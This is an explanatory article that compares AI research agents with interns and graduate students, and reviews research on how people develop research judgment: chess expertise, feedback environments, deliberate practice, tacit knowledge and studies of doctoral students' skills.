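# AI research agents compared with junior human researchers

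## The comparison with interns and graduate students, and what it claims

An AI research agent is a language model that does research over many steps with little human input. It reads papers, plans experiments, writes and runs the code, and reports the results. People who work with these agents often compare them to interns or graduate students, meaning that an agent does assigned work well but still needs someone else to decide what to work on. OpenAI has made building an AI "intern" one of its official research targets.

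A language model is a program trained on a very large body of text to predict what comes next. Training stores what the model learns in its weights, which are numbers. The weights normally stay fixed while people use the model, so an agent that makes a bad decision on one project starts the next project with the same weights. The context does change. It is the text the model can process at one time, including its instructions, its notes and the results so far. Developers wrap the model in a scaffold, software that gives it tools, memory files and a working loop. Many agents have also gone through reinforcement learning, in which a person or a program scores the model's attempts and training changes the weights to make high-scoring behaviour more likely.

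The junior researcher in this comparison is an intern, an early doctoral student or an entry-level research employee who works under a supervisor. Much of a junior researcher's work consists of specified tasks, where someone else has already set the goal and the measure of success. In an open-ended project, the worker has to decide what to test, what evidence would settle the question and when to change course.

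### From graduate student to intern

The best-known version of the comparison comes from the mathematician Terence Tao, who tried o1, an early OpenAI "reasoning" model, on hard mathematical problems in September 2024 and posted his impressions online. With plenty of hints, the model could reach a correct and well-written solution, but it did not come up with the key ideas and made some real mistakes. Tao likened the experience to advising "a mediocre, but not completely incompetent, graduate student" (quoted in Willison, 2024), and said earlier models had been closer to an incompetent one. He guessed that one or two further rounds of improvement, plus links to other mathematical software, might bring a model to the level of a competent graduate student.

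The line went viral, and Tao thought people had misread it. In an interview with The Atlantic the following month, which the UCLA Faculty Association's *Tao on AI* (2024) reproduces, he said he had never meant that o1 equalled a graduate student in every respect. He had been thinking of a research assistant who works through the tedious computations once the mathematician has an idea.

The remark is long out of date as a judgment of AI's mathematical ability. *AI Is Ready for Primetime in Math and Theoretical Physics* (Nicholson, 2026), published on OpenAI's own forum, reports that by March 2026 Tao was calling current models "ready for primetime". But people still grade models by academic career stage. The physicist Matthew Schwartz has graded them by year of graduate school, and Anthropic has asked whether its models could do the work of an entry-level researcher.

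OpenAI used the comparison to set target dates. In an October 2025 livestream, its chief executive, Sam Altman, said it was "plausible" that the company would have an intern-level research assistant by September 2026 and a "legitimate AI researcher" by March 2028, according to Engadget's *OpenAI says it reached its goal of creating an automated research intern*. He also warned that the company might fail completely. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, presented the same dates as a roadmap. The Decoder's *OpenAI targets full-scale autonomous AI researcher by early 2028* describes the roadmap's final goal as a system that can run independent research projects. By July 2026, Noam Brown, a senior researcher at the company, had told The Information that he would choose its GPT-5.6 model over a human research intern for most tasks.

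On September 6, 2026, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* that, by its own measurements, it had reached the intern goal. It defines a "research intern" as a system that can do "well-defined research tasks under human direction", including some that would keep a skilled researcher busy for a few days.

This definition describes a kind of task that someone else has already specified. The few days refer to a skilled researcher's time, so the standard for speed and technique is higher than the word "intern" suggests. But the definition does not require the system to learn on the job or become ready for a more senior one, which is one of the main reasons to take on a human intern.

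In April 2026, on the Unsupervised Learning podcast episode *OpenAI’s Chief Scientist on Continual Learning Hype, RL Beyond Code* (2026), Pachocki said the difference between an intern and a researcher was how long the system could work mostly on its own, or how specific a task it needed. He expected an intern-level system to take a particular technical idea, such as a different way of running an evaluation, and carry it out. He did not expect a system that year that someone could simply tell to solve alignment (the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend). The 2028 system is supposed to need much less direction. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, describes it as one that could set its own research questions.

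Pachocki argued in the same interview that length and specificity largely coincide as measures. A mathematics problem can have a perfectly clear criterion of success, but if it needs a year of work, what to do on the first day is still an open question. So as tasks get longer, the agent has to make more of the choices that a supervisor would make for an intern. The time an agent can work alone is therefore a measure of its judgment, but only partly, since a task can also be long because it has a thousand easy steps.

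### What research judgment consists of

Research judgment is the ability to decide well what to pursue, how much evidence is enough and when to stop, before anyone knows the outcome. The timing matters because almost anybody can say afterwards which experiment was worth running. One part of judgment is choice of direction, the selection of questions and experiments, which researchers often call taste. Much of it seems to be tacit knowledge, know-how that people cannot fully put into words and usually pass on by working with someone.

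Richard Hamming spent thirty years at Bell Labs, AT&T's research arm, and asked in *You and Your Research* (Hamming, 1986) why so few scientists make significant contributions. Part of his answer was that most of them do not work on important problems. He considered a problem important only if there was a "reasonable attack" on it. Time travel, teleportation and antigravity would each have guaranteed a Nobel Prize and any sum of money, but nobody at Bell Labs worked on them. Hamming thought this was correct, because nobody knew how to approach them. Choosing a research direction therefore requires estimating both what an answer would be worth and whether the available methods could get it.

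The biologist Uri Alon plots nearly the same two estimates on a graph in *How To Choose a Good Scientific Problem* (2009). One axis is feasibility, for instance the expected time to finish, and the other is interest, the gain in knowledge that a researcher can expect. Alon crosses out every problem that some other problem beats on both axes. Among the problems that remain, which optimization theorists call the Pareto front, a more interesting problem is always less feasible, and the right choice depends on who is choosing. A beginning graduate student needs an easy problem that gives quick encouragement. Someone setting up a laboratory may want a grand challenge that divides into many smaller projects.

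A problem's difficulty and its interest are both hard to judge. Alon warns that problems that look easy on paper are often hard in reality. He regards interest as personal, and thinks researchers have to learn to recognize what interests them despite the stronger opinions of colleagues. New students and postdocs in his laboratory must wait three months before committing to a problem, and they spend that time reading, discussing and planning.

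Hamming discusses how much evidence is enough in the part of his talk on ambiguity. He said great scientists believe a theory enough to start working on it but doubt it enough to notice its flaws. His example is Darwin, who wrote down evidence against his own beliefs because he would otherwise forget it.

A researcher also has to decide when to stop or switch problems. Alon describes a typical project as starting with a question, A, and heading towards an answer, B. Before long the experiments stop working and the assumptions look wrong, a phase he calls "the cloud". The researcher may then notice a different problem, C, and if it is more interesting and more feasible than B, it makes sense to pursue C instead. Hamming thought the best scientists were ready for such moments because they kept ten to twenty important problems in mind and dropped everything else when a new idea bore on one.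 He also repeated a story, without vouching for it, that physicists at Berkeley had data showing nuclear fission before anyone else did, but had not analysed it because they were busy building more equipment.

Each account is one scientist's reflections on a career. Hamming described the habits of people who had already succeeded, and had no count of those who had the same habits and failed. So the two texts are a good guide to which decisions judgment involves, but a much weaker guide to what makes a person good at making them.

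### Three claims in one comparison

Somebody who calls a research agent a capable intern could be claiming any or all of the following:

1. The profile matches. Agents, like junior researchers, are strong at execution and weak at choosing a direction.
2. The cause matches. An agent's judgment is weak for the same reason as a junior researcher's, namely too little experience.
3. The future matches. An agent's judgment will mature with practice, the way a junior researcher's does.

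The profile claim has the most direct support. In March 2026 The Decoder reported that Pachocki trusted the models with experiments but not yet with designing complex systems. OpenAI said in its September announcement that people still set the company's research priorities and judge which ideas and results to pursue. In the same announcement, OpenAI sorted the text its coding agents produce by type of research activity, and high-level planning made up a minimal fraction.

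That last figure is weaker evidence than it looks. A plan takes far fewer words than the code to implement it, so even if an agent did all the planning, planning would be a small share of its output. The figure also covers what researchers chose to delegate, which may differ from what the agents could have done.

Junior researchers can also look weak at choosing a direction partly because their assigned work doesn't require it. Alon's beginning student gets an easy problem on purpose, and an intern usually gets a specified task because a summer is short. A supervisor who never asks an intern to choose a direction does not know how well the intern would choose.

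The profile claim also doesn't support the other two. A pocket calculator executes very well and can't set a direction, yet nobody expects it to mature. Tao made roughly this point in the 2024 interview, when he named learning as a key difference between AI and graduate students. When he told o1 that an approach had failed, it apologised and followed his instructions for a while, then got stuck again. He said that a model sometimes goes back to the very thing it tried before, and that the user has to start over in a new session. He had more patience with a student who failed a task completely, because the student could learn from it. Tao, whose version of the comparison is the most famous, therefore accepted a limited form of the first claim and rejected the third.

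Pachocki himself argues in *An Alien Mind* (2026), an essay published the same day as the intern announcement, that the intelligence of these systems is "not directly comparable to human intelligence". But he would dispute Tao's picture of a static model. In the April podcast he said that this family of models had always been exciting because it can learn from its context, and that OpenAI uses reinforcement learning to make the models better at this. A model with fixed weights can still learn within a project, and a scaffold with memory files can carry notes from one session to the next. Whether such notes improve an agent's judgment or only its recall is an empirical question.

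The third claim is also ambiguous. "The intern will grow up" might mean that an agent will get better by doing research, as a human intern does, or that the company will replace it with a better one. OpenAI's roadmap from intern to researcher allows for the second, because the 2028 system can be a new model with new weights.

### Why an agent's judgment might be weak

The second claim needs a closer look because inexperience is only one of at least three possible causes, and each implies a different remedy.

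A language model may be inexperienced at research even though it has read far more papers than any student. Alon notes that scientists write papers as the shortest path from question to answer and leave out the wandering in between. If so, a model that learned research from papers has seen few dead ends and few decisions to switch from B to C. The remedy would be practice with feedback. An agent that makes research decisions, finds out how they turned out and keeps a record should decide better on later projects, including those on new topics.

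A second candidate is missing context. The agent may reason well but lack information that everyone in the laboratory has, such as that someone tried the idea last year, that one of the datasets is faulty, or that the result would not change anybody's plans. Pachocki raised a version of this in the podcast when he asked whether models can reach all the files and infrastructure they need for the work, and the host wondered whether today's models would solve many of these problems if they had the context. Hamming saw something similar among his colleagues. Those who kept their office doors closed got more done from day to day, but ten years later they were working on slightly the wrong problems, while those with open doors picked up clues about what mattered. He admitted that he could not prove which way the causation ran. If missing context is the cause, an agent's decisions should improve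 as soon as someone tells it what insiders know, without any practice. Tacit knowledge makes this hard to test, because when a written briefing fails to help, the reason may be that the insiders could not write down the part that mattered.

The remaining candidate explanation is training incentives. Reinforcement learning needs a score, and some abilities are much easier to score than others. Pachocki said in the podcast that it is easier to tell whether a model has solved a mathematics problem than whether it has written a good piece of software. A choice of research direction is even harder to score. The outcome may take months to arrive, a good choice can fail through bad luck, and if Alon is right that interest is personal, two competent judges may disagree about the score. *An Alien Mind* says that current algorithms generally improve easy-to-measure capabilities faster than those that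 are hard to quantify. If this explanation is right, agents' judgment lags because training has mostly rewarded other abilities. Briefings and practice would then do little, and the weakness would persist, even in models that are much better at everything else, until developers changed what the training rewards.

In principle, simple experiments could distinguish between missing information, inexperience and incentives as explanations. Researchers can give the same model inside information, or hold its information fixed and add a record of how its earlier decisions turned out. If neither helps but changing the training target does, incentives are the likely cause. In practice, inexperience and incentives are hard to separate in a model, because the most lasting way to give it experience is to train it. Training on the outcomes of thousands of research decisions would supply experience and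 change the incentives at the same time. A cleaner test is to give the model more research practice while scoring it exactly as before. If it gets better at choosing research directions, it lacked experience, but if it only gets faster and more accurate at specified tasks, the problem was how it was scored.

The three causes can also occur together, and Pachocki mentioned a fourth, that models may not yet be intelligent enough to recognise whether they are making progress. This weakness should shrink with each stronger model, so better judgment in a new model is not enough to identify which cause was at work.

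## How people come to judge well: patterns, feedback and apprenticeship

Experience improves judgment in some fields but not in others, so it may not fix a junior researcher's weak judgment. A chess master or an intensive-care nurse can see in seconds what a beginner misses. In other fields, people with long careers and excellent qualifications predict no better than amateurs. The difference depends mostly on what the work allows a person to learn, and psychologists have learned a good deal about this, starting with chess.

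### Patterns in memory

The Dutch psychologist Adriaan de Groot compared chess masters with weaker players and found surprisingly little difference in how they thought. Masters considered about as many moves, perhaps fewer, but they considered good ones, while weaker players spent their time on the consequences of bad ones. De Groot also noticed that a master could look at a position for five seconds and then rebuild it almost perfectly from memory.

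Chase and Simon (1973), in *Perception in Chess*, repeated the memory test with three people: a master, a strong amateur and a beginner. Each player looked at a position for five seconds and then set up as much of it as possible on an empty board. In positions from the middle of real games, with about 25 pieces on the board, the master placed about 16 pieces correctly at the first attempt, the amateur eight and the beginner four. Chase and Simon then scattered the pieces at random. The master's advantage disappeared, and all three players did worse than the beginner had done on real positions. So the master's better memory was limited to the kinds of positions that occur in chess games.

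To find out what the master was remembering, Chase and Simon timed the gaps between placing one piece and the next. Players put down a few pieces quickly, paused for two seconds or more, then put down a few more. Chase and Simon took each burst to be a "chunk", a familiar group of pieces that the player stores as one unit. More than three quarters of the master's chunks belonged to three types: chains of pawns, standard formations around a castled king, and clusters of pieces of the same colour. Short-term memory holds only a handful of items, so someone who remembers groups instead of single pieces can remember much more of the board.

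The master also recalled more chunks than the others, which a fixed memory span does not predict. Chase and Simon suspected that the master was organising chunks into larger structures, or working out where some pieces ought to be. Later experimenters found that strong players have a small advantage even on random boards. The main effect has held up well, although the original experiment tested only three people.

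Chunks matter for judgment because when a master recognises a formation, the moves that usually work against it come to mind first. This would explain de Groot's finding. Psychologists have estimated that a master knows 50,000 to 100,000 patterns and needs about a decade of serious play to learn them. If research judgment works the same way, an experienced researcher thinks of better experiments first, rather than comparing more experiments than a student does.

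The useful patterns in physics problems are harder to see than those on a chessboard because they aren't apparent from the wording. In *Categorization and Representation of Physics Problems by Experts and Novices*, Chi, Feltovich and Glaser (1981) asked eight undergraduates who had just finished a semester of mechanics and eight advanced doctoral students to sort 24 textbook mechanics problems, without pencil or paper, by how they would solve them. Both sets of people made between eight and nine categories on average, and the doctoral students took longer, 18 minutes against 12. But the undergraduates put together problems about rotating things, or about blocks on inclined planes, while the doctoral students put together problems that could be solved with the same law, such as conservation of energy, even when the problems looked nothing alike.

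To check this, Chi and colleagues wrote 20 new problems that mixed up objects and laws, including a pair that differed only in the question at the end. One undergraduate sorted them entirely by appearance. This student even filed two problems under conservation of energy because their text talked about energy, although the way to solve them was conservation of momentum. A fourth-year physics student used the laws but split the groups up again by object. A graduate student sorted by law and departed from the researchers' own classification on four problems, a professor on only one. (The professor had already spent a long time on the same problems for another task, so that comparison is a bit unfair.)

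The contrast between experts and novices is not absolute. In *The relation between problem categorization and problem solving among experts and novices*, Hardiman, Dufresne and Mestre found that surface resemblance misled experts too, and that novices could sometimes use the principles.

The "experts" in the first sorting experiment were doctoral students, only a few years ahead of the junior researchers in the comparison with AI. Whether someone is "junior" depends on the task. These students were good at recognising which law solves a textbook problem, but they may well have been beginners at recognising which problem deserves three years of work.

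### When feedback teaches the right lesson

People can learn wrong patterns as easily as right ones, so a theory of good judgment also has to explain how they learn the right ones. The most useful account comes from two psychologists who expected to disagree. Daniel Kahneman had spent much of his career on experiments in which intuition failed, while Gary Klein had studied fire commanders, whose intuitions mostly worked. The commanders usually thought of only one option, not the two Klein had expected them to compare. They imagined carrying it out, and changed or dropped it if they foresaw a problem.

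*Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (Kahneman and Klein, 2009) adopts the definition given by Herbert Simon, of the chess experiment, that intuition is "nothing more and nothing less than recognition." Two conditions for expert intuition follow from this definition. The environment must be regular, so that signs a person could notice reliably predict what happens later. The person must also have had a chance to learn those signs through long practice with quick, clear feedback.

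A regular environment can still be uncertain. Poker counts as regular because good bets win more often, even though any one of them can lose. Stock picking doesn't count, because prices already reflect any public information that would predict them. Long-range political forecasting isn't regular enough either. The psychologist Philip Tetlock followed experts' forecasts for years and found them no more accurate than those of untrained newspaper readers, and Kahneman and Klein concluded that the task is impossible. They also warned against trusting confidence, because people usually can't tell where an intuition came from, and a false one can feel as certain as a sound one.

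Much of the earlier disagreement about experts came from studying different experts. Shanteau (1992), in *Competence in experts*, pointed out that decision researchers had mostly studied fields like clinical psychology, while cognitive scientists had studied fields like physics. In the research Shanteau reviewed, the professions with real expertise included livestock judges, astronomers, test pilots, grain inspectors, chess masters, physicists and mathematicians. Stockbrokers, psychiatrists, college admissions officers, court judges and intelligence analysts did badly despite their experience. The successful professions tended to have predictable outcomes, good feedback and material that doesn't change while someone examines it. Larrick and Feiler, in *Expertise in Decision Making*, describe a clear consensus since the 1990s that expertise in decision making exists but develops only under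 particular conditions.

Nurses, physicians and auditors appeared on both of Shanteau's lists, one of professions whose experts judge well and one of professions whose experts judge poorly. An auditor, for example, can be very good with accounts receivable and much worse at spotting signs of fraud. Kahneman and Klein call this "fractionated expertise" and think it is normal.

Physicists' place on the good list is therefore evidence about their physics, and doesn't show that they are good at choosing what to study. Learning to choose projects looks more like learning to judge college applications. An admissions officer predicts from little information how someone will do years later, and never finds out how the rejected applicants would have done. Similarly, a researcher rarely finds out what the abandoned projects would have produced.

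Feedback can also mislead. The psychologist Robin Hogarth called a learning environment "kind" if its feedback is accurate and reliable, and "wicked" if the feedback is missing or biased. His example of someone in a kind environment, repeated in *Is teaching a 'wicked' game?* (2015), is a meteorologist, who knows a lot about how weather develops, has plenty of current data, and then sees whether the forecast was right. To illustrate a wicked environment, Hogarth borrowed the story of an early 20th-century physician who often sensed that a patient was about to develop typhoid. The physician checked by feeling patients' tongues without washing his hands, and so gave them the disease he had predicted.

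A laboratory head might have a hunch that one project will succeed and give it the best student and the most equipment. If it does succeed, the hunch will look like insight, even though the extra resources may explain the success.

Brooker (2019), in *Kindness, Wickedness and Safety*, quotes a later formulation in which an environment is kind when the setting where people learn matches the setting where they use what they learned. By this test, coursework and specified tasks can give students accurate feedback every day and still prepare them badly for an open-ended project, where nobody has checked that the problem has an answer.

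One part of research judgment is knowing how much evidence is enough, and there is direct evidence that training and experience did not suffice to teach it. In 1969, Amos Tversky and Kahneman asked a group of methodologists and statisticians, two of whom had written statistics textbooks, what sample sizes they would choose in realistic situations. As Kahneman and Klein recount, these people trusted their intuition, chose badly, and failed to apply rules they certainly knew. Tversky and Kahneman told researchers to calculate sample sizes instead of guessing. Weak feedback may partly explain the error. A study too small to detect a real effect looks just like a study of an effect that doesn't exist, so the researcher blames the hypothesis.

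### Practice, and how much it explains

People often improve little through ordinary work, which is why musicians practise between concerts. In 1993 Anders Ericsson, Ralf Krampe and Clemens Tesch-Römer gave the name "deliberate practice" to structured activities designed specifically to improve performance. They argued that differences in how much of it people do largely explain why some become experts. Their best-known evidence came from violinists' estimates of their own past practice. By the age of 20, the best group had averaged more than 10,000 hours, the good group about 7,800 and the least accomplished about 4,600. Popular writers turned this into the "10,000-hour rule".

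Critics replied that the hours might partly be a result of talent, since people tend to give up things they do badly. Macnamara, Hambrick and Oswald (2014), in *Deliberate Practice and Performance*, tested the wider claim by pooling 88 studies with 11,135 participants. The average correlation between hours of practice and performance was 0.35. Squaring a correlation gives the share of the variance, roughly the differences between people, that practice explains in a statistical sense. Here that was 12%. The share was much larger in some fields than in others:

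| Field | Variance in performance explained by practice |
|---|---|
| Games | 26% |
| Music | 21% |
| Sports | 18% |
| Education | 4% |
| Professions | less than 1% |

Macnamara, Hambrick and Oswald later issued a correction (*Corrigendum*, 2018). Other psychologists have since cited an overall figure of 14%, which still leaves most of the variance unexplained.

The figure for professions comes from only seven results on 321 people, in computer programming, military flying, football refereeing and insurance sales, but not research. The percentages also describe differences between people, not how much anyone improves, so a low figure does not mean that training doesn't help people get better at a job. If all the pilots in a squadron have trained for the same number of hours, hours cannot explain who flies best, although none of them could fly without the training.

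Macnamara and colleagues' breakdown of activities by predictability is more informative for research judgment. Practice explained 24% of the variance in performance in highly predictable activities such as running, 12% in moderately predictable ones such as fencing, and 4% in unpredictable ones such as handling an aviation emergency. This is roughly what we would expect from Kahneman and Klein's first condition.

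The two camps still disagree about what counts as practice. Defenders of the original theory say that it concerned solitary exercises set by a teacher for one student, and that the meta-analysis included many other activities. Critics can point to the finding that practice explained only 5% of the variance in studies where people or computers logged the hours as they happened, compared with 20% where interviewers asked people to recall them. In *Is the Deliberate Practice View Defensible?* (2020), Hambrick, Macnamara and Oswald were still asking whether the view was viable as a testable theory.

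Choosing a research direction is hard to practise deliberately, because nobody can choose thirty thesis topics and see how each one turns out, the way a violinist can play a difficult passage thirty times in an afternoon and hear every mistake.

### Whether skill comes in stages

People who expect an intern-level agent to grow into a researcher also rely on the idea that skill develops in stages. The best-known version comes from the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus and his brother Stuart, an engineer, who developed it around 1980 in work for the US Air Force. In their model, a novice follows rules that require no feel for the situation, such as changing gear at a certain speed. An advanced beginner starts to notice things the rules leave out, such as the sound of the engine. A competent performer chooses a goal and a plan, and feels responsible for the result. A proficient performer sees at once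 what matters but still has to work out what to do, while an expert usually sees that at once too.

This resembles the usual account of a research career, in which people carry out instructions early and exercise judgment late. But psychologists, including Fernand Gobet and Philippe Chassy, have objected that there is little evidence for separate stages and that experts deliberate more than the model allows. Klein's fire commanders support the second objection, since they recognised an option at once and then tested it in their heads before acting. One fourth-year student in the physics experiment gives limited support to the first, because sorting by law and by object at the same time looks more like being partway through a gradual change than being at a separate stage.

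Fractionated expertise is a more serious difficulty. The auditor who is an expert on receivables and a beginner on fraud is not at any one stage, so "intern level" means little unless it refers to a specific task. The Dreyfus brothers also described how people change when they do become experts, which doesn't imply that everyone who keeps working will become one. Tetlock's forecasters had long careers in their subjects and never became skilled at forecasting.

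### Why a researcher's own projects are too few

A rough calculation shows how little a researcher can learn about choosing projects just from whether the projects succeed. Suppose 20% of projects in a field succeed, and one researcher chooses well enough to succeed 30% of the time. That is a large advantage, with 50% more successes. How many finished projects would it take to show that it isn't luck?

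By the usual standards, a test should have at most a 5% chance of reporting a difference where there is none, and an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it is real. For a true success rate *p₁* and a known comparison rate *p₀*, a standard approximation for the number of projects is:

n = [ (1.96 × √(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 0.84 × √(p₁(1 − p₁))) ÷ (p₁ − p₀) ]²

The 1.96 comes from the 5% standard (counting differences in either direction) and the 0.84 from the 80% standard. With rates of 0.2 and 0.3, the square roots are 0.4 and about 0.458, so the top of the fraction is about 1.17. Dividing by the difference of 0.1 gives 11.7, and squaring gives 137 projects.

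At two projects a year, this would take 68 years. The estimate also assumes that everyone knows the field's success rate. To compare two researchers at the same rates and standards, an observer would need about 294 projects from each. With ten projects each, the researcher who is worse at choosing them would have at least as many successes as the better one about 40% of the time.

People can learn something without this much proof. Very large differences show up sooner, so a researcher who succeeded half the time would need only about 17 projects to stand out from the 20% rate. People can also learn more from a project than whether it succeeded. A researcher who discovers that a contaminated sample ruined the experiment doesn't have to conclude that the idea was bad. But deciding why a project failed also takes judgment, and people do it after they know the outcome.

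If some researchers nevertheless learn to choose well, they probably learn from signals that arrive more often. Small experiments are the most obvious source. Someone who runs ten quick tests a week gets about 140 results in 14 weeks. These results are good for learning what will work but less useful for learning what is worth doing, because a test can succeed on a question nobody cares about.

Researchers can learn to make the larger choices by watching their colleagues' projects. In a group of ten people who each finish two projects a year, an attentive member sees 137 outcomes in about seven years, including failures that never reach a journal. The observer knows less about each project than the person who ran it, but may be more honest about why a project failed.

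A mentor's reaction is the quickest feedback. A student who brings five ideas a week to a supervisor gets 137 reactions in little more than six months, usually with reasons attached. This is close to a kind environment for learning what the supervisor thinks. But the supervisor may be wrong, having also learned from few and slow projects, and a laboratory can pass on bad taste as efficiently as good taste.

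### What passes between people

Mentors also pass on knowledge that they could not write down. The classic study of this concerns the TEA laser, a new type of gas laser that worked at atmospheric pressure, which a Canadian defence laboratory announced in early 1970. The sociologist Harry Collins found seven British laboratories that had built one or were trying to, and interviewed their members in depth. *The TEA Set* (Collins, 1974) reported that nobody he had spoken to had succeeded using written sources alone, although a considerable literature existed and several had tried. The laboratories that succeeded had visited or telephoned one where the laser already worked, or had taken on someone from it. Yet a person who had already built the simpler version of the laser could build another in a few days.

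Scientists withheld some of the missing knowledge on purpose. One at the Canadian laboratory told Collins that an article always contains enough to show that the work was done, but never enough to let anyone else do it. Others answered visitors' questions truthfully but volunteered nothing. Openness would not have solved the problem, though, because the builders themselves did not know which details mattered. Collins gave an example in a later *Physics Today* Q&A. Someone working from a circuit diagram would naturally put the heavy capacitor on the bench, but the wire to the top electrode would then be too long, its inductance would be too high, and the laser would not work. Someone who had visited a working laboratory would have seen the capacitor held up close to the electrode in a metal frame, and would have copied the frame whether or not they knew the reason for it.

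Copying also spreads mistakes. One source laboratory supplied the equations for the shape of its electrodes and left the impression that they had to be machined very precisely, which one British group could not do. Meanwhile, another British laboratory filed its electrodes roughly to shape from templates, an American one used lengths of aluminium banister rail, and both lasers worked. Collins thought collaboration might have saved the struggling group six months and £2,000.

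Western scientists managed to repeat Russian measurements of sapphire only in the summer of 1999, about twenty years after the originals. Collins (2001), in *Tacit Knowledge, Trust and the Q of Sapphire*, attributes at least part of the delay to tacit knowledge.

A laser is a favourable case for learning by contact because it either works or it doesn't, so a visitor who has misunderstood something soon finds out. Research taste has no such test, so although people may also learn it through contact, the laser study cannot show that what they learn is correct.

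Tacit knowledge can sometimes be made explicit. Kahneman and Klein describe nurses in a neonatal intensive care unit who could tell that a baby was developing a dangerous infection before the blood tests came back positive. At first the nurses could not say how they knew. Researchers then questioned them in detail about particular cases and compiled a list of signs, some of them new to the medical literature and a few the opposite of the signs in adults. The list became the basis of a training programme for new nurses. A blood test would soon show whether a nurse had been right, but someone who interviewed senior scientists about why one project looked more promising than another might have to wait years for an equivalent check.

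## What experience adds to a human researcher's skills

Psychologists and education researchers have also studied researchers directly, by giving them experiments to design or by scoring their writing. Experience seems to help, but much of the measurable gain is in carrying out research, which capable interns are usually described as already able to do. There is much less evidence that experience improves researchers' choice of direction.

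### Designing experiments inside and outside one's field

In *The Generality/Specificity of Expertise in Scientific Reasoning*, Schunn and Anderson (1999) gave 40 people the same problem about the spacing effect, the finding that people remember material better when they leave gaps between study sessions. Four were professors who studied memory, six were professors of social or developmental psychology with similar publication records, and thirty were undergraduates who had never taken a course in psychological research methods.

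Participants read two explanations of why spaced study improves memory and had up to 40 minutes to determine by experiment which was right. The first was that people link a memory to the setting in which they formed it. Spaced sessions therefore create links to more settings, and the test is more likely to resemble one of them. The second was that people forget information more slowly when they encounter it at long intervals, because they may not need it again for a long time. Participants set six variables, such as the number of repetitions and the type of memory test, in a computer program, which simulated the results.

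Schunn and Anderson distinguished general skills, such as keeping other settings constant between experiments, from skills that require knowledge of memory research. Memory researchers and other professors both did very well on the general skills, while undergraduates did much worse. Only the memory researchers did well on the specialised skills, and the other professors did no better than the undergraduates.

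All ten professors mentioned the theories while designing their first experiment. Among undergraduates, 64% of those with above-median scores on a mathematics admissions test mentioned the theories at any point while designing experiments, compared with 6% of the rest. Those who ignored the theories often varied whatever came first on the screen. More than a third of the undergraduates defended a conclusion about at least one theory using only their own opinions or experience. The undergraduates could read a simple effect off a table nearly as well as the professors, but when the effect of one variable depended on another, they could not tell a real pattern from noise.

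The social and developmental psychologists designed sensible experiments, but they often chose study gaps and test delays of very different lengths, and so left out the cases where one of the theories made an important prediction. All four memory researchers worked out that the first theory was wrong, while far fewer of the other participants did. The memory researchers also ran fewer experiments, an average of 2.8 compared with 4.8 for the other professors, because they could handle more complicated ones.

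Schunn and Anderson describe a similar result from J. M. Schraagen, who in 1993 asked psychologists to design a study of what people taste when they drink Coca-Cola. Professors from other areas of psychology worked as systematically as specialists in the senses, and more systematically than graduate students. But these professors' designs, though logical, were unlikely to work for practical reasons. Knowing what will work in a particular field is part of research judgment, so the result is some evidence that experience improves that judgment.

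With only ten professors, the smaller differences in the memory experiment could easily be due to chance. Professors also differ from undergraduates in more than experience because universities select them, although the stronger undergraduates did only slightly better on the general skills than the weaker ones. All participants received the question and two candidate answers at the start. Schunn and Anderson acknowledge that the task did not involve developing research questions or proposing theories, so it was much closer to a specified task than an open-ended project.

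### What graduate students learn first

Most junior researchers are somewhere between those undergraduates and professors. *Performance-based assessment of graduate student research skills* (Timmerman, Feldon and colleagues, 2013) followed 100 graduate students in science, engineering and mathematics, 55 of them in doctoral programmes. Each student submitted a research proposal in the autumn and another version in the spring. At least two raters scored each proposal on ten skills, from 0 (absent) to 3 (proficient), without knowing who had written it.

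In the autumn, students with at most two semesters of research experience averaged no more than 1, the novice level, on any skill. Those with more experience averaged 2 on only two skills, using the research literature and explaining why the question mattered to the field. They also wrote better hypotheses and presented their expected data better than the less experienced students did.

By spring, the less experienced students had improved at using the literature, explaining the context and writing hypotheses, and scored about as well on these skills as the more experienced students had in the autumn. The more experienced students did not improve on any of the three. Both groups got better at planning data analysis, and the more experienced group also got better at drawing conclusions from data. Neither group improved significantly at discussing limitations and alternative explanations.

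Time spent doing research seems to matter even before graduate school. In *The relationship between undergraduate research participation and subsequent research performance*, Gilmore, Vieyra and colleagues (2015) found that the length of students' undergraduate research experience was the feature most strongly correlated with their skills as graduate students. In interviews, the students themselves emphasised autonomy and collaboration.

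*Detecting threshold concepts through Bayesian knowledge tracing* (Kang, Baker and colleagues, 2022) provides a longer record. It gives average scores for the 84 American doctoral students in biology who submitted something they had written alone, such as a draft paper, an examination or a dissertation proposal, in all four years. A score of about 3 means "proficient".

| Skill | Year 1 | Year 4 | Change |
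|---|---|---|---|
| Presenting results | 0.39 | 1.22 | +0.83 |
| Selecting data for analysis | 0.78 | 1.53 | +0.75 |
| Analysing data | 0.51 | 1.14 | +0.63 |
| Basing conclusions on results | 1.12 | 1.53 | +0.41 |
| Considering alternative explanations | 0.87 | 1.06 | +0.19 |
| Identifying limitations | 0.92 | 1.06 | +0.14 |
| Using controls and replication | 1.30 | 1.43 | +0.13 |
| Designing experiments | 1.92 | 1.98 | +0.06 |
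| Writing testable hypotheses | 1.48 | 1.53 | +0.05 |
| Setting the study in context | 1.90 | 1.82 | −0.08 |
| Using the literature | 1.73 | 1.54 | −0.19 |

Individual scores varied so much that an average change smaller than about a quarter of a point could be due to chance. That leaves four clear improvements, all in handling data and drawing conclusions from it. Students began with middling scores for hypotheses and experimental design and were no better at either after four years.

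Some of the improvement may come from differences in the kind of document rated. A first-year student often has no results to present, and the raters gave a 0 to anything a document did not address. But the students in Timmerman and colleagues' study wrote proposals both times and also improved at data analysis, so the kind of document probably does not explain all of the improvement.

The flat score for hypotheses is harder to interpret. The raters judged whether a hypothesis was clear, plausible and testable, but a hypothesis can be all three and still not be worth testing. A supervisor may also have suggested the hypothesis. The scores therefore show how well students frame a question once they have one, but are weak evidence of how well they would choose among several.

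Kang and colleagues also tested whether a student's score on one skill predicted later improvement on another. They found this for only one skill, using controls and replication. Nine of the other twelve skills they measured, including writing quality, helped predict improvement in it. They think that controls may be a "threshold concept", an idea that students struggle with for a long time and that changes how they see the subject once they grasp it. The predictions were still poor. For example, adding students' scores for experimental design raised the correlation between predicted and actual scores for controls only from 0.014 to 0.084.

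### Whom they learn from

The 84 students belonged to a cohort of 336 at 53 universities. Feldon, Litson and colleagues used the cohort in *Postdocs’ Lab Engagement Predicts Trajectories of Ph.D. Students’ Skill Development* to study which lab members help students improve. Of the students they could analyse, about 35% improved steadily over four years, 13% got worse and then recovered, and the other half stayed flat or declined slightly.

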